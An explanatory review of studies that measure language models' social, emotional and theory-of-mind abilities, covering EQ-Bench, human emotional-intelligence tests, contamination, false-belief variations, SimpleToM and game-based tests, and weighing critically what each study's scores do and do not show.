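Paech presents the 0.97 correlation between EQ-Bench and MMLU as a strength. EQ-Bench was meant to reflect a model's general intelligence, and Paech lists agreement with broad academic benchmarks among the properties of a good test. But the correlation is also a reason to doubt that EQ-Bench measures social skill in particular, because its 60 questions about feelings ranked the models much as MMLU's 14,000 exam questions did. The models' MMLU scores also ranged from barely better than guessing to 86%. Across such a range, most tests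 of language will correlate, because weak models do badly on nearly all of them and strong models do well. Newer studies are more useful for judging whether social scores still follow academic ones among models that are all strong.

### Whether step-by-step reasoning helps

Models do much better at mathematics when they reason step by step. If social questions drew on the same skill, reasoning should help there too. Kim and colleagues tested this with their film scenes, 580 in English and 567 in Korean. The model reads a scene and names the relationship between two speakers in its own words. Human readers had already sorted possible relationships into highly likely, less likely and unlikely. GPT-4o, the best model in the main comparison, named a highly likely relationship for 79% of the English scenes and 69% of the Korean ones.

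Asking models to reason step by step did not consistently help. In English, it lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of highly likely answers by 1.7 percentage points. Switching on Gemini's built-in reasoning raised its share of highly likely answers from 75.9% to 77.6% in English but lowered it from 58.2% to 53.8% in Korean. With built-in reasoning on, Qwen-3-14B gained five points in English and about one in Korean. OpenAI's o3 always reasons, so Kim and colleagues compared it with GPT-4o and found that o3 scored four points higher in English and ten points higher in Korean.

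The paper reports that none of these differences is statistically significant and concludes that reasoning gives no meaningful advantage. That conclusion seems too strong. The ten-point gap between o3 and GPT-4o on 567 scenes is more than three times its approximate standard error, although the two models differ in more than reasoning. Unlikely answers were also less common with reasoning in all six comparisons, though only very slightly in one. Reasoning seems to have helped a little, mostly by preventing unlikely answers.

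The mistakes help explain why the gain was small. In one scene, a police officer asks about a missing elderly man, and the person at the door says "that's my Dad" about someone else in the room. Llama, Gemini and GPT all mistook the officer and the speaker for parent and child. In another scene, a boy tells his father about a girl he is in love with. The scene mentions "Mom" and a parent-teacher meeting, and every human reader recognised a parent and child. The models chose siblings, and GPT-4o's stated reason was that the conversation felt too much like one between peers.

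In the second mistake, the models relied on a stereotype of how fathers talk instead of the evidence. Friendliness can't explain either error, so these models, from 2024 and 2025, had gaps in social awareness. Kim and colleagues examined 30 of GPT-4o's failures in each language. In English, the largest group (37%) came from not combining several cues. In Korean, 46% came from features of the language or culture, such as using the word for "mother" to address a friend's mother.

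Kim and colleagues also gave models some of the missing information, in the form of human readers' judgements of how intimate, formal and hierarchical a conversation was. Most models then gave fewer unlikely answers, but they did not consistently give more highly likely ones. Having the models infer these facts themselves did not reliably help, because they often got them wrong. GPT-4o inferred the speakers' age and gender correctly less than 60% of the time. The researchers suggest that social reasoning needs a fundamentally different strategy from mathematics. A simpler possibility is that reasoning can only use what a model has noticed and what it knows, so it can't supply a Korean norm that the model never learned.

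A test of mental states gives similar results for a newer model. *Social-R1* (2026) reports that a step-by-step prompt left GPT-5.2 at 78% and lowered o3 from 78% to 74%. Both are strong models that may not need the prompt. Built-in reasoning raised the small Qwen3-8B from 53% to 62% but the larger Qwen3-32B by less than one point. De Haan and colleagues found that reasoning models cope better with altered questions about beliefs, which also suggests that the benefit of reasoning depends on the task.

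### A newer model that listened less

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, studied emotional support in 49 models released over 24 months. Each model had short conversations with a simulated user about topics like grief or loneliness, and a model judge scored its replies from 1 to 10 on nine kinds of behaviour. One was advice restraint, or not rushing to give advice when the user wants to be heard.

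Among the leading models, advice restraint had the lowest average score, 8.28, compared with 9.60 for handling safety. It was the weakest behaviour in only half of the combinations of model and test material that Huang and colleagues examined, so their scores do not quite support their claim that it is a weakness of every leading model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 9.17 on restraint and 7.95 on matching the user's emotional tone.

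The clearest failure was between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Advice restraint fell by 2.44 points (95% interval 1.67 to 3.17), and GPT-5 offered unrequested advice almost twice as often. No other step between generations lowered a model's score by more than half a point. The average over all nine behaviours fell by only 0.32, partly because GPT-5 was better at some others, such as recalling what the user had said earlier. A developer who looked only at the average could easily have missed the drop in advice restraint.

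The researchers then told GPT-5 to reflect and validate, and not to advise unless asked. Its restraint score rose by 3.46 points to 9.32, above GPT-4.1's usual level. The gain was 1.67 and 1.50 points when two other models did the scoring, so its size is uncertain, but the improvement was clear with all three judges. Huang and colleagues conclude that training had suppressed the ability rather than removed it, and suspect that developers had rewarded helpfulness too heavily. That explanation is reasonable but untested, since they did not vary the training.

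GPT-5 could hold back from giving advice when instructed to, which counts against the idea that it lacked the skill to listen. But the result doesn't show that it could tell when to hold back, because the instruction gave it the right approach for conversations in which the user wanted to be heard. A model that understood the situation would also have to recognise when somebody wants advice, and one that followed the instruction mechanically could do badly in those conversations. The result also shows that a model's default need not be excessive kindness, since GPT-5's was to solve the problem.

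The study's broader results suggest that general ability carries over to emotional support more than its most striking result implies. Newer generations of models usually matched or outperformed older ones. Among 15 Qwen models, the quality of emotional support correlated at 0.80 with generation and 0.57 with the number of parameters. Switching reasoning on or off in 11 models made no reliable difference overall, though three improved significantly. The study used generation, size and reasoning as stand-ins for capability, so these comparisons don't measure the correlation with academic scores. They suggest that support improves because of changes developers make between releases, which could include better general understanding or training aimed at this kind of conversation.

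### Equal on technical tests, unequal on social ones

*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares models with similar technical results more directly. People judged role-played replies from 15 models. Qwen3.5-397B did much worse than Qwen3-Max, and GLM-5 did much worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the models in each pair perform comparably on science, coding and agent benchmarks. Wang and colleagues infer that social intelligence is "largely orthogonal" to problem-solving, which would mean a correlation near zero.

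Two pairs of models whose academic and social scores diverge cannot show that the two kinds of score are unrelated. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, and some will diverge even if the scores are closely related. If the correlation were 0.8, the difference in social scores between two models with identical academic scores would still have a standard deviation of √(2 × (1 − 0.8²)) ≈ 0.85, where 1 is the standard deviation of social scores across all models. Large gaps would be common. The rest of the ranking also suggests some connection, because GPT-5.1 came first and several of the smallest models came last.

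The pairs show that technical results are a poor guide when choosing between two particular models. Results from another social test may not be much better. GLM-5 lagged in Social Arena but had the highest overall score of the 49 models in Huang and colleagues' study of emotional support.

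## Emotional-intelligence and judgement tests made for people

The strongest evidence that language models have high social ability comes from tests that psychologists wrote for people. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five of these tests to six chatbots, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. The chatbots averaged 81%, while people in the original validation studies averaged 56%. The best score on SESI was 55%, though from older models. These six chatbots have since been superseded too, but the doubts about what such scores mean apply equally to newer models.

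### Five tests and their answer keys

Each test describes short situations and offers a few possible answers. Two are about recognising feelings. In one question in the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU), an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker decides whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The answer key follows appraisal theory, which links each emotion to a particular way of judging events. The Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test (GEMOK-Blends) uses longer stories with details such as a racing heart or a wish to hide, and the test-taker picks the pair of emotions that fits.

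The other three tests are about handling feelings. In one item from the Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM), Surbhi starts a job where nobody is particularly friendly. The options are to have fun with friends outside work, concentrate on the job, make an effort to talk to people, or leave. Experts decided which action is most effective.

The remaining two are parts of the Geneva Emotional Competence Test (GECo). In a Regulation question, you finish an important project and your boss complains that you neglected your other work. You choose two of four thoughts. Two are constructive, such as remembering the client's praise, and two are not, such as deciding that the boss is always unfair. In a Management question, a colleague who has just lost his job is crying, and you have a meeting in ten minutes. The five options are styles of handling conflict: accommodating, collaborating, compromising,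 competing and avoiding. The correct style depends on the circumstances, according to a theory of conflict management, and each style is correct in four of the 20 questions.

The table gives average scores in per cent. The last column is for people whom Schlegel and colleagues recruited themselves. These participants answered the original questions, taking short versions of STEM and STEU.

| Test | Six models | People, validation studies | People, 2025 study |
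|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | 78 | 60 | 63 |
| GEMOK-Blends | 85 | 67 | 68 |
| STEM | 78 | 52 | 69 |
| GECo Regulation | 86 | 56 | 54 |
| GECo Management | 75 | 45 | 54 |
| Average | 81 | 56 | 62 |

### How far ahead of people the models were

The size of the models' lead depends on which people they are compared with. The 56% figure for people comes from earlier validation studies, whose participants were mostly students, although the University of Geneva's press release *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?* describes people as taking the tests "in parallel" with the models. Against the newly recruited participants, the lead shrinks from 25 points to 19. On the STEU, the lead can almost disappear. *Heartificial Intelligence* (Williams and Rosman, 2025) compared models with psychology students at the University of Sydney, who had averaged 71%. GPT-4o scored 80%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet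 scored 73% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 71%.

The instructions may also favour the models. The two GECo tests ask what the test-taker would think or do, while STEM asks what would be most effective. On the GECo tests, someone who admits that they would resent a boss loses marks, even if they know that resentment won't help. A chatbot has no boss to resent and presumably picks the answer that looks best. The models' lead is largest on the GECo tests, at 30 points each, and smallest on the two tests of recognising feelings, at 18 points each.

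The Regulation scores support this suspicion. Choosing two of the four thoughts at random would score 50% on average, and people scored 54% to 56%. Most adults can probably tell a constructive thought from a destructive one more reliably than that, so people more likely reported how they really react. If so, this part of the comparison compares people's habits with models' knowledge.

### Whether a kindly habit would earn the marks

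The constructive thoughts are always correct on GECo Regulation, so a model could get full marks by choosing the calmest ones without considering what had happened. Some STEM questions have a similar weakness. In a sample question from the University of Geneva, the wrong options include silently resenting a colleague and stealing an idea back, which a friendly model could rule out by tone alone.

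GECo Management is much harder to pass that way. A model that always accommodated the other person would score 20%, the same as guessing. The three most cooperative styles (accommodating, collaborating and compromising) are correct in 12 of the 20 questions, so a model that used only those would score at most 60%, even if it chose perfectly among them. All six models averaged more than that, with Gemini 1.5 Flash the lowest at 67%, so each must have correctly chosen to compete or avoid in some situations.

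If avoiding a conflict also counts as a soft option, the limit rises to 80%, and only ChatGPT-4 (82%) and DeepSeek V3 (85%) exceeded it. But even to come close to the limit, a model would have to know when to accommodate and when to compromise, which takes more than a friendly manner. This is the best evidence in the study that the models were responding to the situations. The results on recognising feelings also support this, because kindness gives little help in deciding whether Alfonso feels relief or hope.

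### The tests that ChatGPT-4 wrote

In the second part of the study, Schlegel and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, just after it had taken the originals and been told the correct answers to the questions it missed. It wrote 105 new situations, with options and correct answers. To check for copying, the researchers had 434 people rate how similar the new situations were to the originals. About 12% closely resembled an original. For example, a situation about a housemate who leaves a mess in the kitchen became one about a roommate who leaves dirty dishes around.

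Another 467 people then took part in five studies, one for each test. Each person took the original and new versions of that test, a vocabulary test, and a second emotional-intelligence test. They also rated how clear and realistic the questions were, and sorted the situations into groups to show how varied the situations were.

People averaged 62% on the original tests and 63% on the new ones, but some individual tests differed widely in difficulty. ChatGPT-4's version of STEM was much easier than the original (93%, against 69%), and its version of GEMOK-Blends was much harder (47%, against 68%). Scores on the original and new versions correlated at 0.46 on average. The originals correlated at 0.32 with the second emotional-intelligence test, and the new versions at 0.24. The researchers could show statistical equivalence only for average difficulty, though differences on the other measures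 were small.

A later article, *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, argues that being able to both solve and construct such tests reflects "a high level of conceptual understanding". The results give this some support. People who did well on the original tests tended to do well on the new versions, so ChatGPT-4's answer keys can't have been arbitrary.

But ChatGPT-4 had dozens of examples to imitate. It also set the correct answers itself, and in several of its GEMOK questions only a few people chose the answer it had marked as correct. It may have noticed something that most people missed, or it may have been wrong. The scores can't show which. Writing a tempting wrong answer takes some knowledge of how people misjudge situations. The STEM results suggest that ChatGPT-4 lacks some of this knowledge, because its test was easy and few people chose its wrong answers.

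Writing questions and answering them are also different skills, as GPT-3.5-turbo's mistakes on its own SESI questions showed.

### Memorised questions

The complete STEM, STEU and GEMOK questions are online, so the models may have seen them in training. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, measured such memorisation for four well-known questionnaires on personality, values, morality and dark traits. They hid the most informative word in each statement and asked 21 models to supply it. The average model succeeded 39% of the time and GPT-5 79%. The study shows that memorisation is a realistic worry, although some of the hidden words are guessable and none of the questionnaires tested emotional intelligence.

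Schlegel and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4's new questions only to people. Testing models on them too would have been a natural check. A high score would weaken the objection that models had memorised the answers, at least for models other than ChatGPT-4, which might just reproduce the answers it chose when writing the questions.

Their other results suggest that word-for-word memory was not the main cause of the high scores. Copyright restricts publication of the GECo Regulation questions, yet the models scored highest on that test. The models also tended to miss the questions that people found hard (*r* = 0.46), which recall of stored answers would not explain.

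A model could still have learned the general logic of the questions from the many books and websites that recommend constructive thinking. People learn social rules from others too, so this becomes a problem only if the model applies a familiar rule when the details no longer fit. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found this with moral judgements. Four models' ratings of 30 published scenarios matched people's ratings, but matched them much less well after small changes in wording. For example, people thought it was far worse to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than for the release of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models rated the two about equally.

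Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, ran a related check on the STEU. They first removed nine questions whose answers might reasonably vary with a person's background. They then gave 15 models the remaining questions, unchanged, along with a profile of the user that had no bearing on how the characters felt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91% without a profile, 80% when the user was wealthy and well connected, and 77% when the user was disadvantaged. Scores changed significantly in 11 of the models, nearly always for the worse. On the definition of understanding used here, this counts against the stronger models in particular, because an irrelevant detail changed their answers. Some smaller models, such as Ministral 8B, hardly changed, but they had scored lower without a profile.

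### A teamwork test with an unpublished key

Another way to limit memorisation is to use a test whose answers are not public. Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024) did this in *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*. They used a situational judgement test, a type of test employers use to see how applicants would handle difficult moments at work. For each of 12 teamwork situations, the test-taker marks the best and the worst of four actions. In one situation, you and a team member are having a heated but factual argument about how to do a shared task. You can suggest a mediator, ask to postpone the discussion, try to refute the other person's arguments until they give in, or insist on your own solution.

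The test's developers asked 109 consultants in team development to rate every action, and the answer key counts the highest-rated action as best and the lowest-rated as worst. A test-taker gains a point for each correct choice and loses one for marking the best action as worst or the reverse, so scores run from −24 to 24. Random answers would average zero. Mittelstädt and colleagues compared five chatbots, which each took the test ten times in German, with 276 people applying to train as pilots.

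| Test-taker | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.4 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 17.5 |
| You.com | 16.8 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 14.5 |
| Pilot applicants | 14.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13.9 |

The first three outscored the applicants by more than chance would explain, and Claude led them by about 1.6 standard deviations of the applicants' scores. The applicants were a demanding comparison group because they were well educated, wanted the job, and came from a group that does unusually well on such tests. They were also young and 87% male, so they don't represent people in general.

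The chatbots' judgements were fairly fine-grained too. Their ratings of all 48 actions, from 1 to 10, correlated with the experts' at 0.78 to 0.87. When they missed the correct answer, they usually chose the next best one. But these figures are averages, and the chatbots were not always consistent. Gemini and You.com each called the same action the best in one run and the worst in another.

A habit of choosing friendly answers could explain part of this result. Experts in teamwork probably favour cooperation, and in the argument about the shared task, two of the options are conciliatory and two are attempts to win. Mittelstädt and colleagues do not report how a rule such as "choose the most cooperative action" would score. On one question, all five chatbots missed the best action in all ten runs, although 59% of the applicants found it. This shared failure suggests a common bias, but the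 answer key is kept secret to protect the test, so readers cannot tell whether the chatbots were too soft or too firm.

### Newer tests in 2026

In *Artificial Professionalism*, Ahmed, Mansoor and colleagues (2026) gave six newer models the official 22-question practice paper for a situational judgement test that the UK uses to select doctors for specialist training. Candidates study from such papers, so the models may have come across the answers, a risk that Mittelstädt and colleagues had tried to avoid.

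*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a better check on memorisation. Experts wrote 480 new items based on the same theory of emotional intelligence as the MSCEIT, and nine models answered them in Chinese and English. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the questions with fixed answers, with 64% in Chinese and 57% in English. GPT-5 came second in both languages.

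These models are newer than the ones that averaged 81% on the older tests, so their lower scores are unlikely to reflect a decline in ability. Memorisation may have raised the earlier scores, or the new questions may be harder. Both explanations remain possible because the main results compare the models with one another, not with people. Models have scored above the human average on another new test from 2026, so unfamiliar questions do not always remove their lead.

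The models did worst on hidden emotion. In one question, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without saying what is wrong with it, and the junior replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" The correct answer is "dissatisfaction", but most models chose "grievance". They often mistook restrained resistance for hurt. A habit of sympathy would make this error more likely, but so would a failure to notice the reply's sharp tone.

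### Whether the score means the same thing in a model

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, object to the whole comparison with people. A psychological test is calibrated on a particular population, they argue, and its scores may lose their meaning outside it. They express the relation between an answer and the underlying ability as:

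score on question *i* = *α*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ × ability + error

Here *α*ᵢ reflects how easy the question is, and *λ*ᵢ how strongly the answer depends on the ability. A comparison between two groups is fair only if these values are the same for both, a condition called measurement invariance. A person and a model with equal ability should then have the same chance of getting any question right. GECo Regulation probably fails this condition, because a person's answer depends partly on how they usually cope with setbacks, while a model's depends on whether it knows which thoughts psychologists recommend.

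Personality and attitude questionnaires provide the clearest evidence of such a failure. *GYROval* (2026) reports a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 questionnaires. These questionnaires often contain statements that point in opposite directions, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". People who agree with one kind tend to disagree with the other (correlations of −0.69 to −0.82), but models that agreed with one kind tended to agree with the other too (0.61 to 0.81). This fault should matter less in tests with correct answers, where agreeing with everything earns no points.

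The evidence from those tests is mixed. In both Schlegel's and Mittelstädt's studies, a question's difficulty for people correlated at 0.46 with its difficulty for models. People and models therefore found some of the same questions hard, but a question's difficulty for people accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in its difficulty for models.

Answer keys built for people can also be wrong about particular cases. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) reports that when Dalal and colleagues had people review a sample of a model's "wrong" answers on the STEU, the reviewers found some of them reasonable. The tests also assume Western norms for showing emotion.

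Employers trust situational judgement tests because people's scores help predict how they will behave at work. Mittelstädt and colleagues say it is unclear whether this holds for chatbots. Lv and colleagues provide some early evidence, because they also compared the nine models' replies in emotional conversations. GPT-5 ranked second on the questions with fixed answers, but last in Chinese conversation and second to last in English. In Chinese, Kimi K2 ranked seventh on the questions and second in conversation; in English, it ranked sixth and first. Across all nine models, the two sets of published scores correlate at about −0.25 in Chinese and −0.1 in English. There is no sign of a positive relationship, but nine models are too few to rule one out.

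One conversation shows how a model can do well on test questions and poorly in its replies. A woman had cooked an anniversary dinner, and her husband came home late without a gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, recognized that the comparison hurt her and said so. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and then listed possible solutions, similar to the unrequested advice Huang and colleagues found in its emotional support.

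## Theory-of-mind questions: stating a belief and using it

Lv and colleagues compared models' answers to questions with their replies in conversation, but the two dealt with different situations. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and feelings to others and to use these in reasoning. Tests of it allow a stricter comparison, because a tester can use one short story to ask both what a character believes and what the character will do. The stories seldom give a model any reason to be kind, so they also show how much models can get wrong when friendliness plays no part.

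### The false-belief test

Psychologists designed the false-belief test in the early 1980s to find out when children realise that someone can believe something untrue. In one version, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it, reads the label. The child has to say what Sam thinks is in the bag. The correct answer is "chocolate", and a child who answers "popcorn" has reported the bag's actual contents instead of Sam's belief.

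The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave language models 40 tasks of this kind. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains them with the popcorn story. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do, according to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025). Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning language.

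Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to these stories. In one version the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn and the label no longer matters. The model that Ullman tested, text-davinci-003, still answered "chocolate". Kosinski replied, as quoted in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), that Ullman had taken only two of the 40 tasks and written eight new stories, and that the character's belief was true in all eight. Eight stories are too few to measure how often a model fails, but they were enough to show that a model could pass the original test without keeping track of what Sam could see.

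In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container stories one step at a time to find where models went wrong. The models often failed to infer that a person who sees a transparent container also knows what is in it. This failure is narrower than lacking any concept of belief, but it leads to the same wrong answer.

### Reasoning models on altered stories

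Ullman's stories are public, so newer models may have learned the answers. De Haan and colleagues therefore wrote new stories with the same kinds of alteration and gave them to GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini, and Claude with its reasoning switched on and off. The models made almost no mistakes on the standard false-belief stories. On 14 questions about the altered stories, with half marks for partly correct answers, Claude scored 10 with reasoning and 7 without it, GPT-5 scored 9.5, and DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini each scored 9.

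In one story, Jake puts children's toys in a shoe box, closes it, labels it "nike shoes" himself, and then reads the label. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake would believe the box contained shoes. When the researchers asked why, Claude corrected itself and pointed out that Jake had just put the toys in the box. Claude evidently had what it needed to answer correctly but didn't use it the first time.

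Every model did poorly on two of the alterations. In one, Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag of water and goes to school. Lin moves the flower to an aquarium, and Adu comes back into the room. Adu should be able to see where the flower is, but only GPT-5 earned at least half marks. In the other, Lin moves the flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase, and all the models scored zero. Claude's reasoning summary described this story as a "classic false belief task" and wrongly concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

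De Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories require a mental picture of the room. The explanation from Pi and colleagues fits at least as well. The models did well on a story about a see-through shoe box, which states that you can see what is inside. Readers of the transparent bag story have to infer this. That story also mentions that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, which may lead readers to expect a mistake. The study reports no human scores for the altered stories, and some people might also expect Adu to go to the chest.

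Benchmark results that de Haan and colleagues collected from an earlier study show the same habit on a larger scale. In one set of stories, similar to the one about Adu, the character's belief is sometimes false and sometimes true. OpenAI's o3-mini, set to reason at length, got 99.5% of the false-belief questions right but only 28.5% of the true-belief ones. GPT-4o showed the reverse, with 38.5% and 80.5%. The two models' averages are similar, at 64.0% and 59.5%, and hide this difference. A model that treats every character as mistaken would score much like o3-mini, and it would be following a fixed pattern, just as a model that is always kind would be.

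### Three questions about a can of Pringles

*SimpleToM* (2024), a dataset by Yuling Gu and colleagues, tests whether models can use what they know about a character's beliefs. It contains 1,147 two-sentence stories in which somebody lacks an important piece of information. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions, each with two options:

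- Is Mary likely to be aware that the chips are mouldy? (No.)
- What will Mary likely do next: pay for the chips or report the mould? (Pay.)
- Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The awareness question tests explicit theory of mind, the ability to state what someone believes or knows. The behaviour and judgement questions test applied theory of mind, the ability to use that belief to predict or judge what the person does. All of them depend on the fact that Mary can't see into a closed can, so anyone who answers the awareness question correctly should find the others easy.

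Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, gave these questions to three small open models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% on awareness, 28.9% on behaviour and 26.2% on judgement, where guessing would give 50%. Its overall score was 51.5%, which looks like guessing throughout. In fact the model was almost always right about what people knew and usually wrong about what followed from it. Saxena and colleagues measure the difference as a gap:

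gap = explicit accuracy − applied accuracy

applied accuracy = (28.9 + 26.2) / 2 ≈ 27.5

gap = 99.4 − 27.5 = 71.9 percentage points

The gap was 63.6 points for OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B and 21.0 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B. A small gap isn't always a good sign, because a model that does poorly on both tasks also has one. Qwen's gap was smaller partly because it recognised the characters' ignorance less often than GPT-oss-20B did, in 83.4% of the stories.

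Larger models had the same weakness. According to Saxena and colleagues' summary of the original study, frontier models such as GPT-4o scored above 95% on awareness, below 50% on behaviour and below 25% on judgement. GPT-4o scored 49.5% on behaviour. Those models date from 2024. Gu and colleagues also found that scores varied greatly across types of situation.

Friendliness can't explain the errors of judgement, because the models blamed Mary for a defect she had no way of seeing, and the friendly answer is that she behaved reasonably. Friendliness might contribute to the errors about behaviour, however. An informed shopper would report the mould, but reporting it is also the more public-spirited act, the kind that models preferred in SocialEval. A story in which knowledge and good conduct lead to different actions could separate these causes. Suppose a coat in a charity shop has a banknote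 hidden in its pocket. An informed shopper might quietly buy the coat, while a model with a preference for good conduct would have the shopper hand in the money.

A preference for negative answers could also produce part of the gap. The character in a SimpleToM story is always unaware of something, so the correct answer is always "no" for awareness and "reasonable" for judgement. A model that always chose the negative option would score 100% on awareness and 0% on judgement. GPT-oss-20B scored 100% and 3.1%. It scored 69.6% on behaviour, where neither option is negative, so it may have much less difficulty applying beliefs than its gap suggests. This preference can't explain Llama's 28.9% on behaviour. Adding stories in which the character does know about the problem would show how much the preference affects each model's score.

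### Missing ability or unused ability

Saxena and colleagues consider two explanations for the gap. A model may lack some of the reasoning needed to infer an action from a belief, or it may have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it when it answers normally. To investigate, they gave the models several kinds of help.

For the reminder, a model first answers the awareness question. The researchers then place that question and the model's answer above the question about behaviour or judgement. For the example, they show the model one answered behaviour question from a similar story. For brief retraining, they use an answered question of this kind to adjust a small set of added parameters, test the model on a new question, and reset the parameters before the next question. The table shows the percentage of behaviour (B) and judgement (J) questions that the models answered correctly.

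| Help given | Llama, B | Llama, J | Qwen, B | Qwen, J | GPT-oss, B | GPT-oss, J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | 26.2 | 50.7 | 74.0 | 69.6 | 3.1 |
| Instruction to think step by step | 32.7 | 38.3 | 46.6 | 74.4 | 71.8 | 8.0 |
| Reminder | 63.2 | 34.0 | 62.0 | 85.4 | 74.8 | 17.6 |
| One answered example | 66.0 | 14.0 | 60.5 | 45.4 | 73.4 | 26.8 |
| Brief retraining | 37.1 | 26.4 | 55.0 | 74.5 | 71.4 | 5.3 |
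| Reminder and retraining | 69.7 | 33.7 | 66.4 | 86.4 | 77.3 | 18.7 |

The effect of the reminder is the best evidence of unused ability. The reminder contained only a question about the story and the answer Llama had just given, yet it raised Llama's score on behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%. So Llama must have been able to infer Mary's next action from her ignorance in many stories where it normally went wrong. GPT-4o improved similarly in the original study, from 49.5% to 82.8%.

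But a reminder also points the model to the fact that matters, which is that Mary doesn't know about the mould. Real conversations don't come with such hints, so noticing the fact unprompted is arguably part of the skill, and a model that needs the reminder lacks that part even if it can do the rest.

The improvement from examples is harder to interpret. The character always takes the uninformed action, so one answered example could teach a model to pick the naive option without thinking about beliefs. The judgement scores support this suspicion, since Llama's fell from 26.2% to 14.0% and Qwen's from 74.0% to 45.4%, which would be odd if the example had taught the models to take the character's point of view. Retraining has the same weakness because it uses the same answered question.

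Saxena and colleagues conclude that improvement with help shows a model can do better than its normal score, but not that it already had all the knowledge it needed. They also don't treat the remaining errors as proof that the ability is missing, since another kind of help might work. In DynToM, a harder test, models have to say how a character's beliefs and feelings change over five scenes. Even when the researchers gave models a table with the correct mental state for each scene, Llama got only 22.0% right, compared with 19.7% without the table. Since Llama no longer had to work out the mental states, its difficulty lay in reasoning about them, or at least in using the table.

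The three models have between 7 and 20 billion parameters, far fewer than today's frontier models, and Saxena and colleagues leave open whether the gap persists in those larger models. Even in small models, the gap is inconsistent. It ranged from −0.8 to 8.5 points on OpenToM, a test with longer stories.

### Knowing the other player's move

With Mary's story, the model still only has to answer questions about somebody else. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, argue that nearly all tests share this limitation. They distinguish literal theory of mind, which a model shows by answering questions about others, from functional theory of mind, which it shows by adapting its own behaviour to them. Suppose someone always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors. A model that predicts rock every time shows literal theory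 of mind, but it shows functional theory of mind only if it keeps playing paper.

Riemer and colleagues had models play simple games like this with very simple partners. Some models predicted well but played badly, and others did the reverse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this a "knowing-doing gap". If a model can have either ability without the other, a high score on a belief test is poor evidence of how it will behave, for instance when it has to keep track of someone's beliefs in order to persuade them.

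Models have done better in more recent tests using games. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared models with people in two games. In the inspection game, the player was an employee who chose in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while the employer, a computer program that adapted to the player, chose whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 clearly outperformed people. It did best against the most sophisticated of the three programmed opponents, while people did slightly worse as their opponents became more sophisticated.

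Some of the older models did poorly until the researchers made them predict the employer's move before choosing their own. GPT-4.1's average payoff then rose from 18.5 to 27.8, about the human level. This resembles the effect of the reminder in SimpleToM, but the models may not have improved by using beliefs better. DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned much more with this prompt, although DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse. Without the prompt, DeepSeek had chosen to work in only 1.4% of rounds, so varying its choices may have been enough to improve its results.

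GPT-5's success shows that a model can adapt to an opponent, at least one that follows a program. Such an opponent's moves have regular patterns, which a good player could exploit without any idea of what the other side believes. The games also involve little of the tone, history and unspoken wishes that make most social situations difficult.

### From mental states to dialogue

*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) uses real conversations from counselling, emotional support and appeals for charity donations. In the literal task, a model reads part of a conversation and chooses the best of four descriptions of what a speaker believes, wants, intends, feels or knows, or of how far the speaker trusts the other person. In the other task, the model sees only a list of these mental states, not the conversation, and chooses which of four continuations actually followed.

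GPT-5 scored 93% to 95% on inferring the states, depending on the type of conversation, but only 15% to 17% on choosing the continuation. Guessing would give 25%, so something in the wrong continuations must have led it to choose them. Most of the other 13 models did about as badly. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 80% to 87%, so the low scores don't reflect a limit of language models in general.

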